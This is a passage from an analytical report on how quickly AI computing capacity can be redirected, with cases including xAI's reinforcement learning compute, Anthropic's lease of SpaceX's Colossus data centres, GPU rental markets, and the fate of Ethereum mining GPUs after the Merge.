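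The timing matters more for redirection than the amount. The company that develops an advance can start freeing up chips weeks before outsiders know about it, so they may see almost no delay between the advance and its wide use. Competitors can't start freeing up theirs until they hear the news.

### Reasoning models and the move to reinforcement learning

The arrival of reasoning models is the closest match so far to a sudden software advance, and it shows the competitors' position more clearly. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning, but did not disclose most of the method. From that day, other developers had a strong reason to move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

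xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the easiest to follow because it compared its own models in public. It released Grok 3 in February 2025. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, also from DeepLearning.AI, xAI spent at least ten times as much compute on pretraining it as on pretraining Grok 2, and then used reinforcement learning mainly on math and coding problems. Grok 4 followed on July 9. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, picked out xAI's statement that it had spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* relays the company's description of this as reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, Colossus. The time from the o1 preview to a developer reporting about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining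 was thus 300 days, or nearly ten months.

xAI's launch presentation showed Grok 4 using the same pretraining compute as Grok 3, *P*, plus about *P* for reinforcement learning. Grok 3 had used 0.1*P* for reinforcement learning, so that part grew about tenfold. Total training compute less than doubled, from 1.1*P* to about 2*P*. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* instead reports a more than tenfold increase in total training compute. That is inconsistent with equal pretraining, and it probably comes from applying the reinforcement learning figure to all of training.

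DeepSeek's figures for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, fit the same upward trend. It reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's extra training, between 5 and 6 percent of the 2.66 million used to pretrain the underlying V3 model. The highest publicly known ratio of extra training to pretraining rose from about 5 percent to about 100 percent in six months.

xAI probably spent very little of the ten months moving chips. It had between 150,000 and 200,000 GPUs in Colossus when it released Grok 3, and it could reassign them without asking a landlord or another company. DeepSeek clearly had chips to spare as well. The 2,048 GPUs that had trained V3 could have supplied 147,000 GPU-hours in three days.

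The training run itself took longer. Suppose *P* was 3 × 10^26 operations, toward the low end of outside estimates. At 40 percent of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would need 43 days. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, because some sit idle while others finish long attempts, and at 20 percent the run would take 87 days. The two Grok releases were 142 days apart, so on these assumptions the run took 30 to 60 percent of that time and left xAI 55 to 99 days for preparation, testing and release. Even a slow handover of the cluster, lasting several days, would be a small part of that remaining time. If xAI used only part of Colossus, the run could have taken much longer, leaving less time for everything else.

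Quantum Zeitgeist reports that xAI's improvements to its infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as compute-efficient. If that applied to the whole run, the 43 days of training would have taken 258 days without the improvements. A company that had moved all its chips to reinforcement learning in September 2024 would have finished no sooner than one that first spent several months improving the method, and would have used far more compute.

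Developers also needed enough reinforcement learning tasks with answers that a program can check. A model soon stops learning from tasks it always solves or always fails, so with too few tasks, extra chips mostly retrain it on what it has already learned. xAI's early work was mostly on math and code, where checking is easy, and it had to build a much larger collection of tasks before a run the size of Grok 4's made sense.

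The next new training method might spread faster, because developers now have the tools, tasks and experience to run reinforcement learning on this scale, which most had never done in 2024. AI also does some of the engineering. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5.5* that its coding agent, Codex, studied weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing work within each chip, which made token generation over 20 percent faster. If total output rose by as much, a service on 100,000 GPUs would gain the equivalent of 20,000 more, which is more than the number guessed for all of Sora.

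However, reasoning models were a fairly easy case. They kept the same basic design as earlier language models and ran on the same chips, and DeepSeek published a working recipe after four months. A method that differed more from current practice could take more than ten months, and companies would still spend most of that time learning to use it.

### Sudden surges in demand

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on March 25, 2025, and users made a huge number of requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Two days later, Altman announced temporary limits and wrote that the company's GPUs were "melting". Free users had to wait for the new feature. Altman later told Bloomberg that OpenAI had borrowed compute from its researchers and slowed down other features to cope. He didn't say how much compute OpenAI moved, but this is fairly good evidence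 that a large AI company can move chips from research to a product within days when it has a strong enough reason.

The limits came quickly because a 10 percent shortage of GPUs soon makes the service unusable, and engineers can limit requests almost at once, while moving more chips may take days. If each picture occupies a GPU for 10 seconds, one request a second needs ten GPUs. With nine, the company finishes 54 pictures a minute while 60 requests arrive, so the queue grows by six a minute for as long as demand stays the same.

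OpenAI and Google both used such limits in November 2025. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced on November 28 that free users could make six videos a day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI and Google quietly limit free Sora, Nano Banana Pro*. Google cut free users of its new image model, Nano Banana Pro, to two pictures a day, and stopped promising free users five prompts a day on Gemini 3 Pro, its best language model at the time. Paying Sora users kept their old limits, and anyone could buy more.

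Limits like these also redirect compute, since each request a company refuses from a free user leaves capacity for someone else's. They require no new software and no negotiation with the users they affect. After a major software advance, a company could cut free use of its old products on the first day and give the chips to the new model. But the limits also suggest that Google and OpenAI, which have some of the largest fleets in the world, either couldn't find enough other chips quickly or didn't think the extra free users were worth using them for.

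Microsoft has a slower and less painful way to change its mix. It decides where new GPUs go, so it doesn't have to take working chips away from anyone. The company uses GPUs for its own AI products and also rents them to customers of its cloud business, Azure. On Microsoft's earnings call in January 2026, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that new capacity goes first to the company's own products, such as its Copilot assistants for office work and programming, then to research and development, and Azure gets what remains. Azure's revenue had grown 39 percent in a year. Hood said that growth would have been above 40 percent if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

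The speed of this method depends on how fast new chips arrive. If a company's fleet doubles every year, the share that arrived in the last *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*). If the company sent every new chip to one job, that job would have about 6 percent of the fleet after a month, 16 percent after three months and half after a year. This would be fast enough to launch a new product, but much too slow for a company that thought a software advance had made most of its current work obsolete.

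### The contest for compute inside a company

Before a company can redirect its chips, someone has to persuade it to use them differently. The best account of this process is a February 2026 Financial Times report based on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, which the Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. According to the report, researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project. Over the preceding months, those who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little to test their ideas.

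Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with his approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years at the company.

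Pachocki may well have been right, and a company with limited compute has to reject most ideas. But solving continual learning might count as a major software advance, and a senior researcher with a strong record couldn't get the chips to pursue it his own way. If the next advance comes from outside a company's main line of research, its leaders could take longer to take it seriously than the rest of the process of redirecting compute would take. That delay should shrink once there are compelling results, as it did after o1, when few developers needed persuading that reinforcement learning was worth a large cluster.

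OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the newspaper's account. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that extended beyond any single product. Both accounts could be true if most of that research concerned language models, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown that would show whether it did.

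People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the teams working on OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, felt neglected and short of resources. Yet Jin and Toonkel report that researchers elsewhere in OpenAI, who could see each group's chip count on an internal dashboard, were surprised that Sora had so many. Video generation uses so much compute that a team can have a large share of the chips and still not have enough. A dashboard like this makes it easy to find chips to redirect, but it probably also makes the arguments worse by showing every group what the others have. Brockman told Kantrowitz that deciding how to allocate compute was getting more painful over time, even as OpenAI built more data centers.

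Outsiders mostly hear about disputes that ended with chips being moved. A company has good reason to announce that it dropped one product for a better one, but much less reason to reveal that it cleared a cluster for a method that then failed, or that two departments argued for half a year without moving any chips. Tworek's case became public only because he left and people talked to a newspaper. The usual delay after a promising but unproven advance is therefore probably longer than these cases suggest. Routine transfers, such as DeepSeek's nightly switch, also rarely make the news. They are much faster, but they don't require anyone to give up work they want to keep.

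## How fast can computing capacity pass from one company to another?

A company that makes a software advance may not have enough chips to use it fully, and the quickest way to get more is usually to rent them. In the fastest large transfer so far, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, arranged to take over a data center with more than 220,000 GPUs within a month, and probably did. But the owner had little use for the site. When another customer is using the chips, its contract can delay a transfer for months or years.

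### Anthropic takes over Colossus 1

xAI trained Grok 4 on the cluster it built at Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX acquired the site along with xAI in February 2026. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's compute. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts this at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available "within the month".

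Anthropic was badly short of chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. At 80-fold a year, usage triples in three months, and at tenfold it grows by 78 percent. If Anthropic had bought exactly enough compute for its plan, it would have ended the quarter with about 60 percent of what it needed.

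The deal seems to have come together quickly. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Anthropic "misanthropic" in February and met its senior leaders only the week before the announcement, though other talks may have started earlier.

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, on most paid plans. It also stopped lowering some subscribers' limits at peak hours. It can't have had the whole site running by then, though it also credited its other recent compute deals. A company that knows more chips are coming can also run its existing ones closer to capacity for a few weeks, so customers may notice the effects of a transfer before it happens.

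SpaceX published the price two weeks later, when it filed to go public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up, and either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg put the total at nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

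By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add GB200 chips there throughout June. Most of the compute would go to inference for Claude subscribers. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of both companies' filings, reports that SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, put the total across both sites at about 325,000 GPUs. At the full monthly fee, that is about $5.30 per GPU per hour.

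It's harder to establish when Anthropic started using the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centers, assumes Anthropic was using them by June 1, because the announcement promised access by the end of May. Epoch AI tracks data centers largely through satellite images, which show cooling towers and substations but can't show whose software is running. Its image from June 15 shows no major change at the site since February, but a change of tenant wouldn't necessarily produce one.

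SpaceX's accounts give some indirect evidence of the timing. "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5 percent in the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the third-quarter share was about $1.68 billion a month, more than the full monthly fee in the original deal. So SpaceX had almost certainly handed over the chips by the summer, but quarterly accounts are not detailed enough to show whether it did so in May or in late June.

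Even a handover at the end of June would have been much faster than building the site. According to Epoch AI, construction started in April 2024 and the last chips arrived in July 2025, bringing the site to 276,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic had access to all of it by June 1, it took 26 days to get capacity that xAI had spent 15 months building.

### Why SpaceX could spare the site

Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because the company had already moved training to Colossus 2 (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). SpaceX described the deal in its filing as a way to make money from "unused compute capacity". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Axios that Grok's user base had never grown large enough to use the site's full capacity.

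It is unclear how much of this capacity was idle. Axios also cites a report that Musk's company was getting only 11 percent of the potential of its chips, but is unsure whether the cause was weak demand or inefficient use. A well-run training job reaches about 40 percent of peak speed. If the 11 percent figure is also a share of peak speed, the company might have been running about a quarter of its chips efficiently and leaving the rest idle, or running all of them inefficiently.

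SpaceX had also found the site hard to use. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that network delays caused problems when SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site had aging networking equipment and several generations of Nvidia chips. Mixing generations hinders training because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Colossus 2 uses only Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to Tom's Hardware.

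These problems mattered much less to Anthropic, which wanted the chips for inference, where small groups of GPUs can work separately. It already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs as well as on Amazon's and Google's chips, so it had most of the software it needed. It could also gain training compute indirectly by moving some subscribers' requests to Memphis and switching the chips that had handled those requests to research. A company that wanted one large training cluster would have had more trouble with the same site.

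The extension to Colossus 2 may not have been a harder test, even though SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, there. The site was still growing, so SpaceX could give Anthropic newly installed chips without interrupting that training.

The Colossus case is therefore good evidence that 200,000 or more GPUs can change users in one or two months when the owner wants a tenant and the tenant has working software. It is much weaker evidence of how fast capacity could move if every data center were full of valuable work. Even in this case, SpaceX could move its training out of Colossus 1 only once the newly built Colossus 2 was running.

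### How cloud companies sell their chips

Most customers rent chips in one of four ways, which differ a lot in how soon the owner can get the chips back.

| Type of sale | When a new customer can start | When the owner can take the chips back |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contract | When new chips arrive or the previous tenant leaves | At the end of the term, or after a notice period if there is one |
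| Reserved block | On the booked date, often days or weeks ahead | At the end of the block |
| On-demand | Within minutes, if any chips are free | Usually when the customer stops paying for them |
| Interruptible | Within minutes, if any chips are free | After a warning of seconds or minutes |

Large AI companies rely mainly on multi-year contracts, because no other kind guarantees them hundreds of thousands of chips. SpaceX says its contracts typically last three years, and either party can leave with 90 days' notice. Many other contracts are probably harder to leave. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market listing includes about $895 billion of commitments of all kinds. Only about $214 billion of that carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as the supplier raising the money to build. These figures are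 only a rough guide to installed chips, since much of the money is for capacity that doesn't exist yet.

A reserved block gives a customer a set number of GPUs for fixed dates. In 2025, Amazon let customers book up to 64 GPU machines, usually with eight GPUs each, as much as eight weeks ahead and for up to about six months. Blocks suit a company with a single training run to do, but a few hundred GPUs are far too few to train the largest models.

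On-demand customers pay by the hour or second and can leave at any time. The cloud company doesn't promise to have a machine free when they come back, so during a shortage many keep paying for machines they aren't using. Amazon gives two minutes' warning before taking back an interruptible machine, often called a spot instance, and Google and Microsoft give as little as 30 seconds. A cloud company that suddenly wanted chips for its own AI could take back spot instances first, but in a tight market it may have few of them.

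These terms govern who controls the chips, but they generally let the tenant choose what to run on them. If Anthropic developed a much better model, it could run that model on the chips it rents from SpaceX without asking SpaceX. Long contracts therefore do little to slow a software advance by a company that already rents a lot of compute, but they are a serious obstacle for a small company with a breakthrough, which would have to outbid the existing tenants, license its method to one of them, or sell itself.

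### Ninety days' notice

SpaceX chose short contracts so that it could get its chips back. At the end of May 2026, Musk described the Anthropic deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but said that if compute became very scarce, SpaceX might need it back. Under the June prospectus, neither side could give notice in the first three months, which together with the 90 days of notice makes roughly the 180 days Musk mentioned.

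He also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI took actions that "harm humanity". Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. SpaceX's published terms mention only the notice period, so it's unclear whether Musk could use this right to remove Anthropic sooner.

SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on June 1 that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to sound confident, because it would have had to publish the agreements in full if the SEC had decided that its business depended substantially on them. But the statement was plausible at the time, because AI companies were competing for every large cluster they could find.

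By October, the two companies had agreed to longer terms. Anthropic's filing that month gave a ceiling of $120.5 billion and a fee of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March under the other. If SpaceX made a software advance in early December 2026 and wanted all its chips back, it would have to wait until early April for those under the first agreement and until the end of May, nearly six months, for the rest. Under the June terms, it would have waited three months.

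The monthly fee rose by about $1.85 billion between June and October. That increase would rent about 230,000 more GPUs at $11 an hour each, roughly what SpaceX's large customers pay for Blackwell chips. This assumes that the price of the original 325,000 didn't change. Anthropic therefore probably added almost as many chips in the second half of the year as it had taken over in Memphis, but most of the added chips must have been new.

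SpaceX has other computing customers with similar exit terms. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the startup Reflection AI pays $150 million a month.

A rich company can get a lot of extra compute within months, but at a higher price. Anthropic reported in its amended filing that it received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year commitments. Its total spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77 percent that quarter, to $9.9 billion. Because of the higher price, its stock of chips grew more slowly than its spending.

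A notice period can also lead to a new price for the same tenant. In November 2026 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if data centers became scarce, SpaceX could cancel Anthropic's agreements and offer it the same chips at two or three times the price. Musk answered that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became cheap. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the exchange.

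Palihapitiya was thinking about political limits on new data centers, but a major software advance could have the same effect by making each chip worth more. If the tenant had the advance, it could probably afford to outbid everyone else. It would then keep the chips, and the owner would get a larger share of the profit. If a rival had the advance, the tenant might be better off subletting at once than waiting for the notice to expire. So an owner has to wait 90 days if the two sides can't agree, but enough money could shorten the wait.

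### Prices and availability in late 2026

In late November 2026, an Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, rented for about $6.53 an hour. Renting 10,000 of them for 100 days would cost about $157 million at that price, which a well-funded startup could afford. But an order that size might well raise the price.

Rents were falling at the time. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the rental market, cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis and the price index Ornn. SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The index for the B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, had dropped 24 percent since mid-October. The price of the older B200 had fallen about 9 percent since early November but was still 48 percent higher than in late August.

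Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has 50,000 H200s, so these may well be some of the chips Anthropic took over in the spring. If so, a third company could be using them within a year of the original deal. SpaceX was looking for a new tenant before Anthropic had left, which could keep the chips from sitting idle between leases.

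A 23 percent discount to the market price suggests that moving 50,000 GPUs at once takes some effort, even for a company that had said its capacity would be easy to redeploy. That number is also small by industry standards. JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, or about 45,000 a day.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Part of it may come from Southeast Asia, where new US rules stop Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips in data centers. SemiAnalysis expects the rules to free up capacity for American customers. But The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that companies that resell leased cloud capacity were finding it harder to get enough.

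Both reports could be right, because a cloud company may have thousands of older GPUs to rent out but no large block of new ones. The amount available also changes quickly. In the spring, Anthropic couldn't keep up with its customers' demand, but by early December a company that needed chips could probably have rented a fair number within days.

### Capacity that is paid for but unused

Some rented chips are idle. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, published at the start of December 2026, reports that some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out capacity they had rented. According to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), GPU brokers told the publication that developers had signed long, expensive contracts to secure scarce chips, and have to keep paying when they finish one training run and aren't ready for the next. One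 of the startups renting out capacity is well known and earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business.

A startup that rents 4,000 GPUs at $5 an hour and leaves them idle 30 percent of the time wastes about $4.3 million a month. It could recover about $2.2 million of that by subletting the idle GPUs at half price, if it found a customer who wanted chips for a few weeks at a time.

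No one has published the size of this market, and brokers have a financial interest in saying it will grow. Still, there are probably many such gaps, because training comes in bursts and the contracts run for years.

Unused capacity is the easiest kind to redirect. A tenant already paying for idle chips can put a new model on them without stopping any work or negotiating with the owner. But some of the capacity for sale today might not be for sale after a major advance, because the startups selling it would want the chips themselves and could withdraw their offers within hours. An outsider might then find nothing to buy on the resale market, although the total compute running the new AI would still go up. Much of the unused capacity is also in separate clusters that belong to different cloud companies, so it would suit inference better than training.

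### DeepSeek-R1 spreads to other companies' chips

Chips don't have to change hands if the developer gives away the software. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on January 20, 2025, under a license that let anyone use them commercially. Microsoft offered the model on its Azure cloud on January 29, and Amazon offered it on its own cloud a day later. Some smaller inference companies were quicker. Huawei began offering R1 on its cloud on February 1, using chips it had designed itself.

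Amazon's first version required customers to set up and pay for whole machines. On March 10, 49 days after the release, Amazon added a version that it ran for them and charged for by the token. Customers who didn't want to manage GPUs could have used another provider, but those who bought everything through Amazon had to wait about seven weeks instead of ten days.

R1 was easy to adopt. It had the same design as DeepSeek's V3, released in December, so the main open-source inference programs could already run it. Its 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on a single machine with eight H200s. Copying a file that size takes seconds, so nearly all of the nine or ten days must have gone to deciding whether to offer the model, testing it, and building it into the clouds' products. Microsoft, for example, said it had put R1 through safety tests and security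 reviews.

These dates show when customers could first use R1 on each cloud, but the clouds haven't published how many chips ran it. DeepSeek itself had too few servers to meet demand, so on February 6 it stopped letting customers add money to their API accounts, and it didn't allow this again for almost three weeks. During that time, customers could run the same model on hardware that DeepSeek neither owned nor rented.

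For a finished model of a familiar design, publishing the weights was faster than even the Colossus deal, because each cloud and tenant could redirect its own chips at the same time. A company with a very valuable advance, however, has a strong reason to keep the weights to itself. It can still use other companies' chips by selling the model through their clouds, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google, but it has to negotiate with each of them and trust them to keep the weights safe.

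## How fast were GPUs outside AI put to new uses?

Owners of GPUs outside the AI industry have switched thousands of them to a new job within minutes, and volunteers have contributed hundreds of thousands within weeks. In those cases the software for the new job already existed, and each machine could do its part alone. When the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped needing GPUs in September 2022, there was no good new job for them. A large part of the fleet moved to other cryptocurrencies the same day, earned very little there, and mostly shut down over the next few months. Few of the cards seem to have gone to AI, although their owners had years of warning.

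### The day Ethereum stopped paying

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency that records its transactions in batches called blocks. Until September 15, 2022, computers competed to add each block by searching for a number that gave a low enough result when combined with the block's data in a set formula. They could find one only by trial and error, and the owner of the first computer to succeed received new coins. This is called mining, and people with more hardware won more often.

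Ethereum's mining formula favored GPUs because it depended on fast memory. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, explains that for each guess, the chip had to read 64 times from a file of about 4 gigabytes, and each result determined where to read next. A chip with faster arithmetic would still have spent most of its time waiting for memory.

Shortly before the change, Ethereum's miners were making about 874 trillion guesses a second. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) equated this to the output of roughly 9.5 million RTX 3080s, a fast gaming card of the time. Since many miners had older cards, the actual number of cards was probably closer to 20 million. Together, the miners earned about $22.1 million a day, according to *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* (De Vries, 2022).

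The Merge, a software upgrade, ended this income immediately. Ethereum now randomly picks who adds the next block from among people who have deposited at least 32 of its coins, worth about $50,000 at the time of the Merge. Faster hardware doesn't improve the odds of being picked, though a larger deposit does. The GPUs themselves hadn't changed, so the Merge comes close to a natural experiment in how fast owners can put a huge fleet of GPUs to other uses.

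Miners moved some of the cards to other coins within hours of the Merge. That day, Tom's Hardware reported that the guessing rate on Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with nearly the same formula, had doubled. The rate on another coin, Ravencoin, had risen from 8.9 to 15.9 trillion guesses a second. To switch, miners only had to point their machines at a different network or start a different program.

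The best measurements come from *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, by Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2023). Each network's public records show how many guesses a block takes on average. The team added up this number for all the blocks found in an hour and divided by 3,600 to get guesses per second. They then converted between coins, because a GPU guesses faster with some coins' formulas than with others. They compared 12 popular GPUs and used the largest ratio they found, so that their totals would be minimums. For example, one card guessed 2.45 times as fast on the coin Ergo as on Ethereum. Ergo's rate rose by 123 trillion guesses a second, so it took in GPUs that could make at least 123/2.45, or about 50 trillion, guesses a second on Ethereum.

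At least 41 percent of Ethereum's mining capacity reappeared across the 20 most affected coins at the peak, on the day of the Merge. Nearly two-thirds of this went to Ethereum Classic.

These coins couldn't support so many GPUs for long. Each coin's network pays out a roughly fixed number of coins a day, so if six times as much hardware competes for them, each card earns about a sixth as much. Ethereum Classic's rate rose from 50 to 308 trillion guesses a second. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reported that the reward for mining it fell almost exactly in proportion, from about 70 cents to 11 within hours. The Ethereum Classic network paid its miners only about $0.5 million a day.

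An RTX 3090, a more expensive gaming card, brought in about $2.80 a day before the Merge. Afterward, Tom's Hardware found that the best coin in a popular mining program paid 65 cents a day, while the card used 80 cents' worth of electricity. An owner who tuned the card to use less power might still have earned 70 cents a day after electricity by mining Ergo directly.

Owners took much longer to stop mining than they had taken to switch to other coins. A month after the Merge, about 23 percent of the old capacity was still mining, according to figures quoted on DSHR's Blog, and owners were shutting down the equivalent of 33,000 RTX 3070s a day. At least 12 percent was still mining on March 1, 2023, according to Kiffer and colleagues. By then, mining paid about an eighth of what the same work had earned on Ethereum. Some miners said on online forums that they kept going because they hoped prices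 would rise, wanted the heat, or believed in the cause.

The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) reported a forecast close to this outcome. Days before the Merge, Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor estimated that other coins could support about 100 trillion guesses a second, which would leave around 90 percent of the network with no use in mining.

Nobody knows how many of the other cards their owners sold, stored or threw away. Many owners had sold theirs before the Merge, when prices were already falling. Hashrate Index, a mining data site, found that three popular Nvidia models lost about 60 percent of their value in the year to August 2022. De Vries pointed out that a former mining card could end up in cloud computing, AI or a gaming PC, and that no one can trace it.

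### Why so few cards went to AI

On paper, the fleet would have added a lot of computing power for AI. Its peak speed would have been about 570,000 H100-equivalents if it had consisted entirely of RTX 3080s, or about 180,000 if it had consisted of the older AMD cards that many miners used, which could mine fairly well but were much slower at AI arithmetic. The true number was probably in between. Colossus 1, the site Anthropic took over in 2026, has 276,000 H100-equivalents.

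The cards had too little memory for much of that speed to be usable. McDonald (2021) found in *Ethereum Emissions* that most mining was done on machines with around six GPUs, and that cards with 8 gigabytes of memory were common. Six such cards have 48 gigabytes in total, less than a single H100. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need 125 of them, or 21 machines. Smaller models did fit, and many of the cards could run Stable Diffusion, an image generator released a few weeks before the Merge. But a person generating images at home needed only one of the 20 million cards.

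The connections between cards were also slow, because mining needs almost no communication. The CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia sold only for mining, is an extreme example. It has the same basic design as the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, and very fast memory, but only 8 gigabytes of it. Its link to the rest of the computer carries about 1 gigabyte a second, a fiftieth of the speed of the network link in the earlier example of copying weights between machines.

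Nvidia had also limited the card's ability to do ordinary calculations. Xing tested an open-source workaround that avoids an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. This made one common kind of arithmetic more than 15 times as fast and some language models more than three times as fast. Xing published these results in 2025, more than two years after the Merge. By then, many owners had presumably scrapped or sold their cards.

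Even the better cards had few potential AI customers in September 2022. ChatGPT came out 76 days after the Merge. CoreWeave, which rented out GPUs for AI and other work, had revenue of $15.8 million in all of 2022 (TheMinerMag, *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin*, 2025), less than Ethereum's miners had been earning every day.

Scattered ownership made the GPUs even harder to redirect. Small operators and individuals still made up most of the network, according to The Block. A customer who wanted 1,000 GPUs would have had to deal with well over a hundred owners of six-card machines, each with its own internet connection and no guarantee that it would stay on. Some owners rented out their cards through online marketplaces, which handle part of the work of coordinating them.

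The long warning did little to solve any of these problems. Ethereum's developers had always meant mining to be temporary, but they kept postponing the end. Sharp recalls in *HIVE's Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*, a newsletter from the mining company Hive, that for five years the Merge was always "6-12 months out". Hive benefited from the uncertainty because it kept competitors away. Miners who left early gave up good money, and those who planned to switch to another coin could do so within minutes on the day of the Merge. PC Gamer noted that Ethereum's guessing rate fell less than expected in the last hours, so many miners must have stayed to the end.

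Some miners may not have understood what was coming. Mark D'Aria, who ran a company that sold used GPUs, told The Block that most small miners were "completely unaware of how dependent they are on Ethereum". They expected to earn similar amounts from another coin, although Ethereum provided 95 percent of all GPU mining income. But even a well-informed owner of six gaming cards couldn't have done much except sell them sooner, because most of these cards had no better use. Warning helps owners prepare when they can see a better use for their chips.

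Unlike Ethereum miners at the Merge, chip owners would have a valuable new use for their chips after a software advance in AI before the old one disappeared. Most of the chips are also in large data centers that already run AI. The Merge is therefore weak evidence of what fraction of today's compute stock could be redirected. It is better evidence that a fleet can be much less useful for a new job than its total speed suggests.

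### Mining companies that became AI clouds

A few mining companies did move into AI, and CoreWeave was by far the most successful. Its founders started the company in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto. According to a New York Times profile, *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025), they renamed it two years later, after cryptocurrency prices crashed, and raised money to buy as many GPUs as possible from struggling miners. They were betting that AI would need the chips. Runtime, a technology news site, reports that other companies had also started asking CoreWeave for GPUs because they couldn't afford the big cloud providers.

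CoreWeave had been working on its new business for about three years when Ethereum mining ended. According to TheMinerMag, its revenue grew more than fourteenfold in 2023, to $229 million, and reached $1.92 billion in 2024. This growth came overwhelmingly from the huge numbers of new data-center GPUs it bought. Mining gave the company some early hardware and experience running GPUs, but its old cards could have provided only a tiny part of the computing it later sold.

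Hive is a better test of what the cards themselves could do. It had about 38,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* reports that they included the A4000, A5000, A6000 and A40. These are professional models with 16 to 48 gigabytes of memory, much more than most mining cards had. Hive was already testing some of the A40s for cloud computing before the Merge.

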